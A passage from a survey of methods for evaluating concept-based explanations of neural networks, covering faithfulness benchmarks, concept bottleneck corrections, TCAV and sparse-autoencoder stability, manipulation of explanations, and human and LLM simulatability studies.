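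Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models, none newer than 2024. One method uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite the text with the concept changed. Five are matching methods, which search for similar existing texts that have the new concept value. Another, LEACE, erases from the internal representation everything a linear classifier could use to detect the concept. The eighth combines ConceptSHAP with TCAV and ranks concepts only for the whole dataset.

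They used two metrics. Error distance measures how far the predicted effect is from the actual one by averaging three distances that compare direction, size or both. Order-faithfulness takes two concept changes to the same text and checks, for each output class, whether the method correctly predicts which change raises that class's probability more. A perfect method has an error distance of 0 and an order-faithfulness of 1, while random guessing would score about 0.5 on order-faithfulness.

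| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by a network without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
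| LEACE (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Rewriting and erasure rank the effects no better than guessing. The best of the matching methods finds similar texts with a fine-tuned DeBERTa network, and part of its lead comes from that network's resemblance to the model being explained. Its order-faithfulness was 0.88 when the explained model was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, but only 0.70 for GPT-4o.

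In earlier work on CEBaB, rewriting by a language model had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because language models and crowdworkers both make small changes to the original text. In LIBERTy, Gemini had to guess how a change in age would affect everything else, while the matched texts came from the same equations as the counterfactuals.

The reference effects are exact only for this way of generating text. GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch, so incidental rewording counts as part of the concept's effect. The text may also fail to express the concept. Annotators could find or infer 94% of the intended concept values overall, but only 85% in the personal statements.

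The same data can show what a model responds to. Toker and colleagues found that GPT-4o reacted weakly to the race, gender and age of job applicants, and they suspect that its developers trained it to do so. In the nurse interviews, however, GPT-4o reacted to race more strongly than any of the other four models did.

### Edits inside the model

Editing the representation avoids having to write counterfactual inputs. *CausaLM* (2020) trains a second version of a language model to forget a concept and compares predictions from the two representations. The results for LEACE, which come from only one dataset, suggest that such edits can be a poor substitute for changing the text.

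Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, measured how much of a model's output depends on concepts that are present in the image. For each CUB photograph, they set every concept to "absent", one at a time, and added up the changes in the output. In a standard CBM with 97.7% concept accuracy, concepts labelled present accounted for only 41.6% of the total change. The other 58.4% came from concepts labelled absent. Their scores should already be close to zero, so setting any one of them to zero should change little, but many small changes probably add up.

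Their own model, CCW-Net, reached 91.3%. Part of this advantage comes from training, which shrinks the vector of an absent concept towards zero, so that setting it to zero changes almost nothing. A result from a flight simulator is harder to explain this way, because there they used a different estimate that doesn't set vectors to zero. When they added 10% noise to the concept labels, the share that ran through present concepts fell from 97% to 72%, while concept accuracy stayed at about 96%.

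Rountree and colleagues state that these are effects of the model's concept representations on its output, not of the input. The duck model would do well on their measure, at 94%, because setting the score to 0 changes the output for 51 photographs, and 48 of those show webbed feet.

### What a successful correction can prove

Researchers usually test corrections without a human user. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* follows the common procedure of replacing predicted concepts with their true values, one group of related concepts at a time, and plotting the accuracy. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), the usefulness of different rules for choosing which concepts to correct first depends on the effort each correction takes, the training method and the data. Verghese and colleagues found that in leaky models, the order can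 determine whether a partial correction helps or harms.

Some papers treat a gain in accuracy as evidence of faithfulness. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that classifies an image from a written caption. Under the heading of faithfulness, it reports that adding one concept typical of the correct class raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes the model most often got wrong. Because whoever adds the concept already knows the correct class, the gain shows that the classifier uses the caption, but not that the original caption described the image.

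The same objection applies to correcting a CBM. Let ĉ be the predicted concept scores, c the true values, y the label and F the final layer. Then

accuracy before correction = P(F(ĉ) = y)

accuracy after full correction = P(F(c) = y)

The second line does not contain the predicted scores, so two CBMs with the same final layer have the same accuracy after full correction, no matter how badly one of them detects concepts. The worse model therefore gains more from correction. If the duck model's water detector were replaced with a coin toss, correction would raise accuracy from about 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 points instead of 5.

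*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also supplies deliberately wrong values to check that accuracy falls. This is a better test of whether the output depends on the scores, but the duck model passes it, with 0% accuracy when every score is set to the wrong value.

Corrections are more informative when they fail. In *SL-CBM* (2026), corrections on CUB helped the paper's own model, which is trained to find each concept in the right part of the image, but made two others less accurate. The paper concludes that corrections can do harm when a model has not learned its concepts faithfully. That is true, but the coin toss shows that a model can also benefit from corrections without having learned the concept at all, so the harm needs another explanation. That explanation is easier to find when the correct rule is known.

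### Data with known rules

*Measuring What Matters* reviewed 123 papers on concept-based models published since 2020 and found that 72 of them used CUB. Besides noise, it found missing and subjective labels in CUB. It also found no clear practical reason to correct the concepts in CUB or in the next two most popular datasets, which cover animal species and celebrity faces. Each of the ten most common datasets had at least one of these faults. When a correction fails on such data, it is hard to tell whether the model or the labels caused the failure.

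The paper therefore generates its own data. One generator draws robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. A robot scores 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 for pointy feet. It loses 3 for knees and 2 for elbows. Robots above 16.5 points are nearly always Glorps. The other generator draws completed Sudoku boards. Its 27 concepts indicate whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true.

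The robots stand for decisions that an expert makes with help from a model. The question there is whether a corrected CBM beats an ordinary network f₀ that uses no concepts:

Gain = P(F(c̃) = y) − P(f₀(x) = y)

where c̃ is the set of scores after the corrections. The Sudoku boards stand for routine checks, where a model answers only if it is confident enough to reach a target accuracy (here 99%) and otherwise asks a person to verify some concepts:

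WorkSaved = share of boards the model answers − average share of concepts a person verifies

### When corrections fail

The ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. With corrections, a CBM whose concepts came from the true rule, apart from elbows, rose from 84.5% to 92.0%, a Gain of about 4 points over the network. Another concept set listed the six foot shapes in the training data instead of "pointy" and "flat". Four in ten test robots had a foot shape that was not on the list, so no correction could describe it. Accuracy with corrections reached only 85.7%, about 2 points below the network. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) had warned that corrections might not work as intended if the concept set is incomplete.

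As with the coin toss, much of the successful CBM's improvement from corrections came from a concept it could not detect. The pictures were so small that its score for "knees" was no better than chance. When the researchers stopped the final layer from using knees, accuracy before correction went up, but correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8. The generator could redraw a robot with only its knees changed, which would test the detector directly, but the researchers only corrected concept scores.

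It also matters who makes the corrections. A simulated expert and a language model were each correct about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections produced 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, and the language model's only 11%. The language model's answers were guesses for knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Swapping only their answers about knees also swapped their results.

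Corrections did the most harm when software had chosen or labelled the concepts. To find out why, the researchers "corrected" each model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no, which removes only the finer detail in the scores and changes no answer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the robots that received corrections. The last three rows are for label-free CBMs.

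| Concept set | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| From the true rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Listed from the training robots | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| The same list, labelled by a vision-language model | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by a vision-language model | −5.2 | −5.2 |

With automated concepts, most or all of the harm from corrections occurs even when no answer changes. The models were relying on leakage, and any correction overwrites it. This could plausibly explain the losses in *SL-CBM* too, though nobody has run the same check on those models. Similarly, in a smaller test on 25 CUB species, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a CBM with human labels from 40% to 71% but lowered that of a label-free CBM from 85% to 45%, although these figures come from a single training run.

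On the Sudoku boards, concepts helped a great deal even without corrections. The standard CBM saved 80% of the work, compared with 3% for the ordinary network. Verifying up to three concepts on each uncertain board raised this to 82%, but verifying all 27 lowered it to 74.5%, because the extra checks took more work than they saved. These changes are small compared with the variation between training runs.

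Small detection errors add up quickly when a decision depends on 27 concepts. Lowering the image resolution reduced concept accuracy from 97.5% to 92.3% and raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25% to 59%. If errors were independent, about half of the boards (1 − 0.975²⁷) would have an error even at the higher accuracy, rather than the observed 25%, so the errors must cluster on certain boards.

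In three of the four types of model tested, including the standard CBM, between 38% and 49% of the uncertain boards stayed uncertain even after a person had verified that all 27 concepts were correct. Most of these were invalid boards that broke only a few constraints. One broken constraint is enough to make a board invalid, but the final layers had not learned this rule well enough to classify such boards confidently.

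## Robustness

Suppose we swap the backgrounds in the duck example, so that the birds on water are now on land and vice versa. The feet stay the same, but all 100 "webbed feet" scores flip, and so do all 100 outputs. If we instead run the original photographs through the model again, every score is the same as before. The explanation is therefore robust to rerunning the model but not to changing the background.

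Researchers use the word for at least five properties.

| Property | What varies | What stays fixed | Where a failure lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability under irrelevant input changes | noise, blur or background | the model, the method and the concept in the picture | the model or the explanation |
| Repeatability across runs | random choices within the method | the model, the inputs and the concept's examples | the explanation |
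| Dependence on example images | the photographs that define the concept, or those it is contrasted with | the model, the method and the layer | the explanation |
| Dependence on layer or training seed | the layer, or the random starting point of training | the model, unless the seed is its own | the explanation, or the model if someone retrains it |
| Resistance to manipulation | whatever an attacker can alter, such as the example images | usually the model | usually the explanation |

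### Irrelevant changes to the input

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a measure of stability for CBMs, having found no standard one. It compares the set S of concepts that are active for a clean photograph with the set S′ for a corrupted copy:

J = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

If two photographs each activate ten concepts and share eight of them, they activate 12 distinct concepts in total, so J is 8/12, or 0.67. Across 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, the paper's own model scored about 0.3 higher on average than the baseline.

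A low J can result from a change in the input or a fault in the model, rather than a fault in the explanation. Heavy blur can hide a zebra's stripes, in which case the score for stripes should fall. In a CBM, the concept scores are also part of the model, so an unjustified change in them is a fault in the model. Swapping the backgrounds lowers the duck model's accuracy from 95% to 5%, and an explanation that stayed the same would have hidden this failure. For concepts extracted from a trained network, it helps to check the activations and output too. If these barely change while the concept scores change a lot, the explanation is more likely to be at fault.

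Mollapour and colleagues also measure stability under image artefacts separately from consistency over repeated runs.

### The TCAV score and its test

Most research on repeatability concerns CAVs. Write S(x) for the directional derivative ∇g(h(x)) · v at an input x. The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which it is positive:

TCAV = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

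A score of 1 for stripes and zebras means a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra output for every zebra photograph. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. The size of the derivative doesn't affect the score, so a class in which every derivative is 0.001 gets the same score as one in which every derivative is 10.

Kim and colleagues screen out meaningless CAVs with a significance test over repeated runs, each contrasting the concept's examples with a new set of random images. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless concept, and tighten the significance threshold because they test two hypotheses.

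A concept can pass this test without being important. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 is only 0.02 above 0.5 but gives t = 0.02/(0.1/√500) ≈ 4.5, which is highly significant.

### Why more images may not help

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an analyst can get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that if the concept's examples are kept fixed, the variance of the CAV (the sum of the variances of its entries) falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images.

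The reason is easiest to see for a CAV that is simply the mean activation of the concept's examples minus the mean activation of the random images. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, give its covariance as

Cov(v) = Σ_c/n_c + Σ_r/n_r

where Σ_c and Σ_r are the covariances of the two sets of activations and n_c and n_r are the numbers of images. Ten times as many random images cut the second term to a tenth. The first term stays the same, but it doesn't show up when every run uses the same concept examples. Five hundred runs can therefore agree closely even if another fifty photographs of stripes would have given a different CAV.

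Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed the 1/N trend on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew. They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose derivatives are so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV can flip their sign.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, work this out for a single input. If its derivative is normally distributed around a true value μ with variance σ²/N, then

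P(S > 0) = Φ(√N · μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If μ is 0, this probability is ½ for every N, so the sign remains a coin toss however many images the analyst collects.

The two papers' recommendations differ. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the TCAV scores, which lowers the variance in proportion to the number of runs. But each run's CAV is then noisier, which moves the average towards 0.5. If √N · μ/σ is 2, a single run with all the images gives a positive sign 98% of the time, compared with 84% for each of four runs with a quarter of the images.

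Schnoor and colleagues (2026) instead use all the images to compute one CAV and replace the yes-or-no vote with Φ(S/τ), where τ is the standard deviation of S due to noise in the CAV. A derivative of 0 then counts as half a vote. If their normal model holds, a flatter version of this function gives a score with the same mean as the multi-run score and no larger variance. Averaging over runs is still sensible with the standard score.

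### Stable but wrong

More data reduces the variance of a CAV, but the CAV does not necessarily converge on the intended concept. Schnoor and colleagues (2026) computed CAVs for ten attributes of the CUB birds and compared the results with two references. The first pooled all the birds with and without an attribute. The second compared birds within each species and averaged the differences, so it depended less on which species tend to have the attribute. As the number of examples grew, the variance fell, but some of the smoothed scores moved slightly further from the species-balanced reference because the CAVs were converging on a direction that partly represented species.

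A variation on the duck model shows that TCAV can give consistent but misleading results. Suppose a network has two activations, one for water and one for webbed feet, each 0 or 1, and its "duck" output is the water activation. We learn a CAV for webbed feet by subtracting the mean activations of the 50 sparrows from those of the 50 ducks, which gives (0.96 − 0.06, 1 − 0) = (0.90, 1). The gradient of the output is (1, 0), so the derivative along the CAV is 0.90 for every photograph and the TCAV score is 1. Repeated runs with random subsets of these birds would nearly all agree, and "webbed feet" would pass the significance test, although the output does not depend on the webbed-feet activation.

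If half the ducks and half the sparrows had been on water, the first entry of the CAV would have been 0 apart from sampling noise. The score would then have jumped between 0 and 1 from run to run and averaged close to 0.5, as it should for a concept the network doesn't use. So the unstable result is more informative in this case. *ICON decomposition* (2026) treats instability and the influence of correlated concepts as separate problems with CAVs, and repeated runs address only the instability.

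### The choice of example images

The contrast images affect a CAV as directly as the concept's own examples do, since the CAV points from the mean of one set to the mean of the other. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) call the choice of these images rather arbitrary and consider it a largely overlooked weakness of the method. For example, photographs of webbed feet would give a different CAV when contrasted with street scenes than when contrasted with birds on land.

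Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence on example images in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with two probe datasets (collections of photographs with concept labels). ADE20k has 19,733 images and Pascal has 10,103.

One method predicted the network's output from the concept labels. Its top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the ADE20k dataset, but plaything and road with the Pascal dataset. Another method, NetDissect, labels single neurons with the concept they respond to most. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets, such as "pool table" from one and "horse" from the other.

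Ramaswamy and colleagues also learned CAVs for 32 concepts from each dataset. The classifiers used to learn them performed well, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They suspect that differences between the datasets caused this. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. The researchers recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but concede that few datasets have concept labels.

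### Concepts harder than classes

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network recognises those objects first and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this, because the concepts are often harder to learn than the classes. They measured difficulty with normalised average precision, which rates how well a classifier ranks photographs and adjusts for how common each concept is. The median was 37.5% for the scene classes and 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal. For CUB, it was 65.9% for species and 2.3% for concepts. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, more than any of the five concepts that contributed most to its explanation.

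The comparison favours scenes over concepts because the network was trained end to end on the scene classes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on top of fixed features. In CUB, noisy labels may also make concepts look harder to learn than they are. The result is still a good reason to doubt that a network detects "screen door" (9.6%) and then uses it to recognise a bathroom.

### How many concepts people can use

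Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how the number of concepts in an explanation affects the people who read it. They recruited 125 participants online. Three groups looked at photographs and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present, and the explanation turned their answers into a score for each of four classes. A fourth group saw ten example photographs per class instead.

| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's output predicted correctly |
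|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column gives the accuracy of the class with the highest score. The study included only photographs for which the correct concepts led to the model's answer, so all the errors in these groups came from people misjudging the concepts. With more concepts, participants took longer and missed more concepts, but prediction accuracy hardly changed. The small advantage over example photographs is uncertain because the standard deviations were 22 to 30 percentage points.

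The researchers conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. This limit comes mainly from a separate question about preferences, in which 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and developers looking for a fault might accept longer explanations.

### Differences between layers

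An analyst using TCAV also has to choose a layer. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) derives conditions under which CAVs for the same concept are inconsistent across layers, which can lead to conflicting conclusions. It also finds that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the image.

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) measures how much TCAV scores vary between layers in three image networks. Its method, also called GCAV, merges the CAVs from all layers into one and translates it back into a direction for each layer. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores across layers for the class "zebra", first for ordinary CAVs and then for GCAV.

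| Concept | GoogleNet | ResNet50V2 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.185 → 0.042 | 0.073 → 0.050 | 0.145 → 0.017 |
| Dotted | 0.218 → 0.019 | 0.063 → 0.046 | 0.130 → 0.021 |
| Zigzagged | 0.232 → 0.027 | 0.051 → 0.049 | 0.095 → 0.031 |

The improvement largely follows from GCAV's training objective, which penalises the variance of TCAV scores across layers. A steadier score is also not necessarily better. He et al. regard "zigzagged" as irrelevant to zebras, but with GCAV it scored as high as "striped" in ResNet50V2 (0.597 for both) and higher in MobileNetV2 (0.628 against 0.600).

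A concept's score may also differ between layers because the model uses the concept differently at each one. Early layers tend to represent edges and textures, and later ones objects, so the output might depend much more on stripes at one layer than at another. In that case, the varying scores describe the model correctly, and a single score for all layers omits this variation.

### Sparse autoencoders and their seeds

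The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data that differed only in the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, whose SAE had about 131,000 features. Even when they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

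Some of the missing features had descriptions that predicted very well when the feature would be active, such as one for words common in formal and legal language. A single SAE therefore misses features that a person could understand. Paulo and Belrose regard its dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a list of the features the model truly uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, extended the test to 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a similar decoder vector, again with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, much higher than in the two earlier tests, but the model was different, the dictionary was smaller, and the encoder vectors did not have to match.

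A feature counts as stable here if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The proportions of stable and unstable features depend on how the SAE enforces sparsity. The table compares four types of SAE, each with about 60 features active at a time.

| SAE type | Variance of activations explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
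| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The SAEs that reconstruct the activations best are the least repeatable. Longer training helps only up to a point. The share of unstable features in TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of the trade-off between reconstruction and repeatability by pooling features from several SAEs and building a new SAE from those that recurred most often.

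Unstable features matter less to the model's predictions. Removing them did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio chosen to account for unstable features being active less often. But they are not just noise, because the unstable features of one SAE together span much the same part of the activation space as those of another. Any two perpendicular axes can describe the same plane, and SAEs with different seeds may similarly learn different axes for the same space. In an artificial dataset with 20 features confined to a plane, SAEs recovered the plane but not the individual features. This shows that the mechanism can cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

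All 96 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) describe the same GPT-2 model, so the differences between them come entirely from the explanations. Training a concept bottleneck model (CBM) with a new seed produces a new model, so two different explanations may both be right, each for its own model.

Repeatability can also reveal a problem that readable descriptions hide. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the SAEs' features reappeared across seeds, even though automatic descriptions of the features could get high scores.

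### Deliberate manipulation

Someone may be able to make a model look better or worse by changing its explanation without changing the model. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered only the photographs that define a concept, changing no pixel by more than about 3% of its range. Every layer they tested in two networks was measured as sensitive to stripes when classifying zebras before the change, and none was afterwards. In another network, the altered photographs made "corgi" and "dumbbell" appear important for recognising honeycombs. The effect varied, and at one layer the importance of "scaly" for green snakes hardly fell.

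Repeated runs offer little protection against this attack. Brown and Kvinge averaged over 70 sets of random images, but the false results persisted because every run used the same altered examples. An attacker also didn't need access to the exact model, since the photographs that hid the stripes from those two networks had been altered using a third network.

The attack by Schnoor and colleagues (2025) changes the CAV itself. In one layer of a ResNet-18, they could push the derivatives for three classes towards either side of zero, moving the TCAV scores closer to 0 or 1. They present this as a worst case.

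He et al. tested manipulated examples of the concept "dotted" on GoogleNet's zebra class. At the attacked layer, the ordinary TCAV score rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the two methods' increases was smaller: TCAV rose from 0.46 to 0.75 and GCAV from 0.37 to 0.53. Merging the layers weakens an attack on one of them, but this was a single case, and the attack did not target GCAV itself.

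## Human interpretability

In the duck example, the "webbed feet" score responds to water, but 48 of the 51 photographs that score 1 show a duck with webbed feet. Someone who looked through these photographs to check the concept's name would accept it. If they looked at only ten, chosen at random, they would have a 51% chance of seeing no sparrow.

When researchers call an explanation interpretable, they may mean any of at least four things, and each needs a different experiment.

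| Property | What people see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | examples that activate a concept | say what the examples have in common, or find one that doesn't belong |
| Preference | explanations of a prediction | choose the better one, or rate each |
| Simulatability | explanations, then new inputs | predict the model's output |
| Usefulness for a decision | new inputs and the model's output, with or without an explanation | make the decision themselves |

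An explanation can be readable without being preferred, preferred without helping people predict the model, and helpful for prediction without helping people with their own task. "Wings" is a readable concept, but nobody would prefer it as a reason for calling a bird a duck and not a sparrow. Most people would prefer "webbed feet" to "water", but it doesn't help them predict the duck model. Someone who believes that explanation will predict "duck" for every bird with webbed feet and match 95 of the 100 outputs, the same number they would match by naming the birds with no explanation. "Water" would let them predict all 100, but it wouldn't help someone who has to name the birds and can see their feet, because that person doesn't need the model.

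### Readable concepts and predictable models

The opposite mismatch between these properties can also occur. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues compared four methods that discover concepts in text, including their own, ECO-Concept. To test readability, they showed participants four cases and asked which one was conceptually different from the others, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also asked participants to infer the model's output from an explanation. These are the results for beer reviews.

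| Explanation | Odd one out found | Output inferred correctly | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 80.8% | 4.52 |
| ConceptSHAP | 48.3% | 83.3% | 4.22 |
| ProtoTEx | 50.0% | 95.0% | 4.28 |
| Cockatiel | 63.3% | 96.7% | 4.13 |
| ECO-Concept | 75.0% | 98.3% | 4.45 |

ProtoTEx's concepts were about as hard to understand as ConceptSHAP's, but people who saw them were much better at inferring the output. This may be because participants seem to have seen the explanation of the same output they had to infer. An explanation that highlights only the compliments in a review reveals that the review is positive, even if nobody can name the concept. Every kind of explanation made people more accurate but less confident, so ranking by confidence would have put "no explanation" first.

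### CBX-Bench

CBMs with different concept sets are hard to compare by concept accuracy because they have no common list of labels. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan et al., 2026) compared them by asking people which explanation they preferred. It used 100 photographs each from CUB, a 100-class subset of ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365. Every pair of explanations from three CBMs (LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite) was compared for each photograph, giving 900 comparisons. Three annotators, mostly students, judged each comparison, giving 2,700 judgements.

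The annotators saw the photograph, its true class, each model's prediction and up to five concepts that contributed most to that prediction. They picked the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad, and the researchers counted both as ties.

All three annotators agreed on only 283 comparisons (31.4%). Two of the three agreed on another 508 (56.4%), and all three gave different answers on the remaining 109 (12.1%). Any two annotators therefore agreed about half the time (0.314 + 0.564/3 ≈ 0.50). If they had pressed the four buttons at random, they would have agreed 38% of the time, so the annotators had only a weak shared preference.

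To rate new CBMs without recruiting more people, Karadag and colleagues use five open-weight models that can read both images and text. Each model sees one explanation at a time, with the same information the annotators had, and scores it from 1 (extremely poor) to 9 (excellent). The five scores s₁ to s₅ are added up and rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

q = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ − 5) / 40

For example, scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 6 give q = (32 − 5)/40 ≈ 0.68. The researchers also asked the models to compare two explanations directly, as people had done, but swapping their order changed the answer in 17% to 33% of cases.

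When annotators preferred one explanation, it also had the better summed score 70.7% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure rose to 83.3% where the annotators were unanimous, but that result may rest on only eight photographs. The figures for the three datasets, 66.7%, 88.9% and 88.9%, are what 4 of 6, 8 of 9 and 8 of 9 comparisons would give, and there were three comparisons per photograph.

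With ties included, the summed scores matched 56.9% of the human judgements (chance is 35%), slightly fewer than the best single model (57.5%). When people had a clear preference, that model matched only 63.3% of their judgements. Part of its shortfall there probably comes from ties, because a single model often gives two explanations the same score, which counts as a miss if people preferred one. The summed scores range from 5 to 45, so they are seldom equal.

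The resulting rankings cover two more CBMs, with each model's classification accuracy in brackets.

| CBM | CUB | ImageNet-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.709 (76.9%) | 0.737 (75.1%) | not tested |
| VLG-CBM | 0.590 (75.8%) | 0.553 (73.2%) | 0.582 (41.9%) |
| CBM-Suite | 0.491 (86.7%) | 0.550 (81.6%) | 0.605 (54.6%) |
| LF-CBM | 0.486 (74.3%) | 0.500 (72.0%) | 0.596 (43.7%) |
| V2C-CBM | 0.309 (83.0%) | 0.371 (84.1%) | not tested |

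The scores measure something other than accuracy, since V2C-CBM is the most accurate model on ImageNet-100 but ranks last for explanations. However, no annotator judged explanations from CaBM or V2C-CBM, so the top and bottom places on two datasets depend entirely on the scoring models. Three of the five people behind CBX-Bench also worked on CaBM, the caption bottleneck model described earlier, and its captions may happen to suit judges that are language models. Among the three CBMs that people did judge, some gaps are tiny, such as 0.003 between VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite on ImageNet-100.

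### What the annotators could not see

An annotator who knows the true class can check whether the listed concepts appear in the photograph and suit the class, but the procedure doesn't check what the model computes. If a model identifies ducks by the water around them, annotators shown a duck on a pond would strongly prefer "webbed feet" to "water" as the explanation, although "water" is correct.

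The scoring models have the same limitation. Their instructions include a criterion called "Concept Faithfulness", defined as whether the weights "reflect plausible discriminative importance". This measures plausibility, but the model being explained can weight concepts in implausible ways. Matching human preferences more closely would not help, because the humans had no access to the model's computation either.

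To be ranked, developers submit their model's predictions and concept contributions for the fixed set of photographs, and the benchmark scores these without running the model. In principle, a list of sensible concepts unrelated to the model could therefore rank first. Karadag and colleagues warn that a top ranking doesn't prove that an explanation is fully faithful.

### Predicting what the model will do

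Simulatability is harder to fake because people's predictions can be checked against the model's actual output. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran an early large experiment of this kind in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, testing heatmaps with 1,150 participants in three real-world scenarios. They found that how much the heatmaps helped people understand the model varied widely between scenarios, and they called for explanations that offer a different kind of information.

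*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to concepts discovered in text classifiers. It used language models as simulators because testing many methods on people would have cost too much. The simulator first reads a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It then usually sees example texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with an explanation of each output. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts, without explanations because they could reveal the answer. The score is the share of outputs it predicts correctly.

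Across 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, non-negative matrix factorisation (the technique behind CRAFT) ranked first. SAEs and independent component analysis tied for second, and single neurons came fourth. Giving no explanation came fifth, ahead of principal component analysis and singular value decomposition. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings. Poché and colleagues concede that there is no proof people would rank the methods the same way.

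Explanations made no clear difference when the simulator was given the class names, apparently because it could infer from a biography that the person was a surgeon and predict that the classifier would output that label. Explanations helped only after the researchers replaced "surgeon" with "Class_0".

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that both versions of the test can mislead. They used other simulators and balanced the test texts so that the classifier had got half of them wrong. A simulator that always gave the true class would score 50%, but simulators given the class names and no examples or explanations scored above 70% on several datasets. To score 70%, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches all of the classifier's correct answers. Presumably, some texts mislead the classifier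 and the simulator in the same way.

Explanations added little, even when they differed greatly in quality. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described its concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "board-certified". Another offered "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the class. The average score was 71.2% for both methods.

To test the version with hidden class names, the researchers invented an explanation method that uses the classes themselves as concepts. It explains the output "Class_0" with the concept "surgeon", which reveals what Class_0 means but not how the classifier works. This method outperformed every real method. The simulators in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might use explanations better.

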